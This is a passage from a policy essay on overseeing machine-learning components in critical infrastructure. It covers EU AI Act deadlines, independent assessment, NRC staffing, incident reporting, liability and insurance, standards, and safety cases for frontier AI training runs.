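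| A program that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | A program that warns a grid's control centre of likely outages, as one precaution among several |

A utility could struggle to tell which of the two grid descriptions fits its own program. The Commission accepts that a wrong forecast of grid imbalances can affect the grid's stability, but it also leaves out a tool that makes these forecasts because it sees no direct link between the tool and the harm.

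A controller that only saves energy would normally be outside the AI Act's infrastructure class for the same reason. The AI controller on the gas vessel saved energy too, but engineers working to IEC 61511 had to allow for the extra demands it placed on the shutdown function. Those demands would probably not bring the controller into the class, even if the vessel belonged to a designated gas supplier.

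Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. According to Legal 500, the test applies to each type and model. An operator could install a learned controller in November 2027 and keep it for many years without coming under the high-risk rules. It is unclear whether retraining the controller every month would count as a significant design change.

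The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden's executive order had moved towards rules that apply across all sectors, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025, as the National Academies note. The rules most often mentioned together cover quite different people:

| Rule | Who it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Suppliers and operators of AI safety components | Duties start in December 2027 |
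| EU AI Act, regulated products | Mainly the product's manufacturer | Duties start in August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| New York's reporting rule | Utilities | The regulator voted in September 2026 for reports twice a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | Audits start in 2028 |
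| White House accord of September 2026 | The AI companies that signed it | Voluntary |

The Illinois audits and the White House accord cover the companies that develop AI models. An auditor at one of these companies can't find out whether a utility in another state has given the company's model control of its protection relays.

### Independent assessment

Developers who test a learned component on their own data can miss a fault in those data. The National Academies give the example of a program that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. If the test photographs also showed bears in snow, the program would pass. The Academies therefore want a verification team that is separate from the developers and collects its own data. They also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, because close agreement is a sign that the requirements are right.

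A developer might train a camera system to detect gas leaks at a chemical plant using photographs of leaks staged with a red gas cylinder, which is visible in every picture. The system's neural network could learn to recognise the cylinder instead of the leaks. It could then score 98 per cent on the developer's test pictures, which show the same cylinder, and still miss most leaks anywhere else.

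An assessor would probably discover this after photographing a few leaks at another plant. To find the cause, the assessor would have to alter the pictures, for example by painting out the cylinder, and see whether the network's answer changed. The training records would then show how many of the other pictures had the same flaw. So the assessor needs independent data, the ability to run the network, and the developer's training records.

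British offshore oil platforms have a strong form of outside review. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The Health and Safety Executive must accept the case before the platform may operate.

An assessor can do most of this work without taking a copy of the model. Suppliers will object to handing one over, saying that the model is a trade secret and that its training data can reveal how a customer's plant runs. Each extra copy is also one more that an attacker could steal. The supplier can instead keep the model on its own computers, run the assessor's pictures through it and return the answers, as long as the assessor can confirm that the plant will use the same version. The assessor can read the training records at the supplier's office.

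Even a good assessor can't check everything in advance. The National Academies find that tests for unfamiliar inputs rest on the assumption that the unusual cases in the test resemble those that will turn up later, which nobody can verify before deployment. They want monitoring built into the system and periodic audits.

### Limits on self-certification

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure checks its own conformity, without an outside assessor. If the supplier has misjudged a hazard, it may rely on the same mistaken assumption when it reviews its own evidence. The 737 MAX did have an outside regulator, the FAA, but Boeing employees who knew of the ten-second simulator test did not report it to the agency.

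Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and it requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature of an airliner until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave, such as the four-second assumption behind MCAS.

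The law has helped but has not removed the conflict of interest. The expert panel it set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against these employees, for example through their pay.

The National Academies want a wider change. They would move away from investigating safety after accidents and require manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used. They compare this to the boards that review research on human subjects, which require researchers to submit the plan of an experiment before it starts and look at it again as the experiment develops.

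The timing of the review also matters. The Academies note that the FAA usually gets involved early in a safety system's development, while the American road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. If an assessor finds in the last month that a controller's training data contain no cold restarts, the supplier has to collect new data, retrain the network and repeat the tests, whereas in the first month it would only have had to change its plan.

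Regulators delegate because they don't have enough engineers, and the designers of a neural network usually understand it better than a visiting official. This is a good reason to let the company run routine tests, but a weaker reason to let it approve the few assumptions on which everything else depends. For the solvent tank, an outsider could check these assumptions in a day. A regulator that checked only such assumptions itself would need far fewer people than one that repeated every test.

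### Regulators' staff and independence

Even that smaller job needs people who understand both machine learning and the plant. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, may soon have fewer of them. In an opinion column for Fierce Network, Stephen Saunders writes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8 per cent and eliminating nearly 200 positions. The NRC oversees 94 commercial reactors on less than $1 billion a year and is also expected to license a new generation of designs.

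An 8 per cent cut to the NRC's budget would save taxpayers little, because reactor owners pay more than 80 per cent of that budget through fees. Even if the budget were $1 billion, the cut would be $80 million, and taxpayers would save at most $16 million of that if fees fell in proportion.

Saunders infers that the administration wants to weaken the NRC's ability to challenge new reactors. The administration's stated reason is that an "outdated and overly risk-averse" regulator is holding back the power stations that AI and other industries need. Slow licensing does harm, and a regulator can be too cautious, but dismissing engineers seems unlikely to speed up reviews unless those who remain review less. Saunders also credits the NRC with building its own expertise in AI and studying how to evaluate adaptive systems. That work would be hard to continue with a smaller staff.

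Guerra and Khlaaf are more worried about the NRC's independence. They argue that an executive order of May 2025 reduced it and put pressure on two long-standing principles: the assumption that every dose of radiation adds some risk in proportion to the dose, and the rule that operators should keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. They object that nobody has a well-tested replacement for these principles, though they don't claim the principles are beyond question. They also see a possible conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms from which they plan to buy electricity.

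Congress created the NRC to address a problem like this one. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so Congress transferred the regulation of power plants to the new agency in 1975. A government that wants more AI and more electricity has similar reasons to separate the people who judge safety from the people who set growth targets.

The National Academies also want regulators to know enough about machine learning to be a "smart customer" of the evidence they receive. High salaries at AI companies make people with this knowledge hard to hire, especially for a state utility commission, which may see one learned controller every few years. Regulators could share a team of specialists that examines a neural network for an aviation authority one month and for a grid regulator the next, while each regulator keeps its own experts on wings or power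 transformers.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

A single plant can learn very little about rare faults. Suppose 200 plants use the same learned controller, and at each plant a cold restart causes a near miss once every 20 years. An engineer might see one case, or none, in a career at one plant. If all the plants reported to the same office, it would receive about ten reports a year, and someone would soon notice that every near miss followed a cold restart.

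The National Academies propose that operators of safety-critical machine learning regularly report crashes and near misses in which the system misread its surroundings. The reports would go to a publicly funded body in each field, independent of the companies. The body would analyse the causes and publish the results, and there would be a way to enforce upgrades to systems already in use. A committee of experts would also regularly update the official test scenarios to reflect recent failures, so that developers could not build a system merely to pass a known test.

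Two American organisations already do parts of this work for other technologies. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe their mistakes, NASA removes their names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA's role is important because it can't punish anyone. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate the causes of chemical accidents. The board publishes recommendations, but it can't fine a company or order it to change.

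An AI reporting system would need both a confidential route for near misses and a public investigator for accidents. People are unlikely to admit a near miss unless the report is confidential. After a fatal explosion, everyone already knows that something went wrong, and the public has a strong claim to a full account.

Companies may still avoid reporting failures, because a report might help someone who is suing them or show an attacker where a plant is weak. Reports would be harder to anonymize than in aviation, because a description of a one-of-a-kind distillation column identifies its owner. The reporting body could publish only the general pattern, for instance that controllers of a certain type mishandle cold restarts. Voluntary reports can't show how often a failure happens, since nobody knows how many cases went unreported, but they can reveal kinds of failure that no engineer had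 listed.

In the EU, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, but not near misses, once the duties take effect. Investigators can also lose their funding. The Trump administration's fiscal 2026 budget proposal would have closed the Chemical Safety Board.

### Liability, insurance and procurement

A company that had to pay for every accident would have a reason to prevent accidents even where no regulator was watching. The EU has moved some way towards this with a revised product liability directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. It doesn't cover a factory's loss of production in a blackout. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew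 it in 2025.

Liability has less effect when the damage exceeds what the company owns. With only a relief valve for protection, the gas vessel with the AI controller would cause an expected $500,000 of damage a year, more than the $300,000 that the controller saves. But if the owner has only $20 million, it can't lose more than that in a burst. At 0.01 bursts a year, its own expected loss is

0.01 × $20 million = $200,000 a year.

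The owner would come out ahead by running the dangerous vessel, and its neighbours would bear the rest of the damage.

Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer liable for the full cost of a burst would have to charge at least $500,000 a year, and the owner would save money by installing a proper shutdown function. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, used insurance in a similar way. It inspected the boilers it covered and required owners to keep them in good order.

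But insurers set prices from past claims, and learned controllers have hardly any, so an insurer might refuse to cover them. One bad software update could also cause claims from 200 plants on the same day, whereas boilers mostly burst one at a time. The layered design of a process plant partly solves this. An insurer can assume that the controller will often cause trouble and base its price on the shutdown function, whose failure rate engineers can calculate. Even so, private insurance would probably be too small to cover a region-wide blackout.

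Operators can change how they buy AI without a new law. They can refuse to buy a learned component unless the contract provides for independent testing, access to training records, notice before every update and prompt reports of failures at other sites. McCann FitzGerald notes that under the draft EU guidelines, an operator that the government has designated as critical does not have to tell an AI supplier about the designation and can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents.

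A small utility has little power to dictate terms to a large AI company. It would have more if many utilities used the same contract, and the framework that the Electric Power Research Institute is preparing could be a basis for one. Common terms would also spare each utility the work of deciding what to ask for.

### Standards that arrive in time

Contracts and laws both depend on standards to define "safe enough" for a particular component. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a supplier organises its work. The rest are still in preparation.

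The delay matters because the law presumes that a supplier who follows such a standard meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the supplier of an AI pressure sensor has to work out how accurate the sensor must be and hope that the authorities agree.

The National Academies observe that standards and regulations are slow to develop, especially when countries try to align them. In the meantime, the Academies suggest guidance documents and regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tries out a system under a regulator's supervision before wider use. Each EU country should have at least one AI sandbox operating by August 2027. The FAA's issue papers serve a similar purpose for a single project. The Academies also want general AI standards to be compatible with those for each industry, so that a supplier of plant controllers doesn't have to satisfy conflicting rules.

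Companies may treat interim guidance as sufficient for years after its weaknesses become known. Nuclear power offers some reassurance. An imperfect first standard did no lasting harm there, because the regulator was willing to abandon it. In 1975, the NRC published the first major study to estimate the probability and consequences of severe reactor accidents. As Guerra and Khlaaf recount, the study relied on uncertain data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. But regulators around the world kept the basic method and now use improved versions.

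### The National Academies' research agenda

Some standards are late because nobody yet knows what they should require. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind the research agenda, says machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems should have an error rate of about one in a billion. Even at 97 per cent accuracy, the error rate is 30 million times higher than that target.

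The agenda lists ten research gaps, two of which concern data. Engineers need better tools for specifying and collecting the data that a component requires, and researchers need public data sets for safety-critical tasks. The National Academies want each data set to include a breakdown of its task into scenarios, with the severity of the possible harm in each. Developers would then try to keep the risk low for every likely mix of scenarios, instead of maximising average accuracy.

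An invented example shows the difference. A controller makes a mistake in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary decisions, at a cost of $1,000, and in 1 of every 100 decisions during a cold restart, at a cost of $1 million:

| Share of decisions made during cold restarts | Average accuracy | Expected loss per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | About $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.98% | About $100,000 |

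The accuracy hardly changes, but the expected loss is ten times as large.

Three more gaps concern what a component learns. Researchers need training methods that still work when conditions change, practical ways to stop a network from relying on clues like the snow behind the bears, and explanations of a network's answers that don't take an expert hours to produce. Another two concern uncertainty. Answers that a network gives with 99 per cent confidence should be right 99 per cent of the time. Existing methods can achieve this for simple answers such as "squirrel", but no general method exists for complicated ones, such as the paths several pedestrians might take.

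The last three gaps concern how to check that a system is safe. The Academies judge that methods for proving properties of neural networks are "orders of magnitude" behind the networks now used for perception, and can't feasibly be extended to give meaningful guarantees about foundation models. They also want ways to evaluate a whole system throughout its life, not only the learned component before installation, and measures of safety specific to each task. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events.

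New Lines Institute's *Making machine learning safe for the world* proposes funding some of this research with $1.5 billion over five years for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules. It also recommends a government working group on how to measure the safety of neuro-symbolic AI. The amount seems reasonable for a problem that affects so many industries. But spending it all on one technique would be risky, because several of the ten gaps, such as the shortage of good data, would remain whichever kind of AI proved best.

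### Safety cases at AI developers

AI companies have started to borrow from these industries too. In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to produce a safety case before they continue a frontier training run, which trains a model more capable than existing ones. Nuclear and offshore operators have long had to make such a case before running a plant.

A safety case for a training run has to be more limited than an offshore operator's, which describes a particular platform, its surroundings and the ways it could fail. Dietterich points out that general-purpose AI has no defined operational domain, except in narrow applications, and could cause a very wide range of harms. A developer can't list everything an unfinished model might one day do, but it can make an argument about the training itself, covering which computers the model can reach, what it could do with them and who can stop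 the run. An outsider could check many of those claims.

The other difference is who accepts the argument. A platform operator can't approve its own safety case, because the industries that developed the practice rely on someone outside the company who can refuse. An AI developer that writes the case, judges it and then carries on training is certifying itself, under heavy commercial pressure to finish. Even without outside approval, requiring the developer to write the argument down would be an improvement, particularly if the document recorded objections as well as answers.

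A utility would have to make its own safety case for its grid and couldn't substitute the developer's. Even if the developer showed convincingly that a model stayed under control during training, an engineer could still connect it to protection relays with no guard.

### Incumbents, paperwork and delay

Certification tends to favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If an independent assessment costs $2 million, a supplier with 400 customers pays $5,000 per customer, while a newcomer with four pays $500,000. Established suppliers also help write the standards and may prefer requirements they already meet.

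Public test sites and data sets, such as those the National Academies recommend, would lower the cost of certification for everyone. Newcomers are also at a disadvantage without certification, because a cautious plant manager will usually buy from a familiar company. Passing a respected independent test gives a small firm evidence to show buyers who might otherwise rely on a competitor's reputation. The firm can also sell a controller for use behind a verified guard. Most of the evidence then concerns the guard, and many suppliers could use the same one.

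The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, because companies can produce a complete set of documents for an unsafe system. The National Academies suggest a test more like a driving test, in which a qualified observer checks how the system performs in different light and weather. United Nations rules already require cars with automatic lane-keeping to pass a standard set of scenarios. Nobody can stage every dangerous situation on a test track, so the Academies would add detailed simulations and use the track mainly to confirm that the simulations are accurate. Documents would no longer be the main evidence of safety, but later engineers would still need them to learn what the original engineers assumed about equipment such as pumps.

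Delaying an AI system does the most harm where the existing system is dangerous, as RAND argued about human drivers. The National Academies accept that society can set the tolerable risk too low, and note that the Wright brothers accepted more danger than any airline passenger would today. A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by allowing limited, supervised use while evidence accumulates.

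In a plant with a conventional shutdown system, the cost of waiting is usually modest. If a review delays the gas vessel's new controller by a year, the owner loses $300,000 in energy savings. A burst costs $50 million, so the review is worth the delay if it removes at least a

$300,000 / $50 million = 0.6 per cent

chance of a burst over the controller's whole life. A review that discovered an inadequate shutdown function would easily achieve this. One that only repeated a sound calculation would not, so regulators should spend their time on new designs and doubtful assumptions, and let operators install a familiar controller behind a familiar guard without a long wait.
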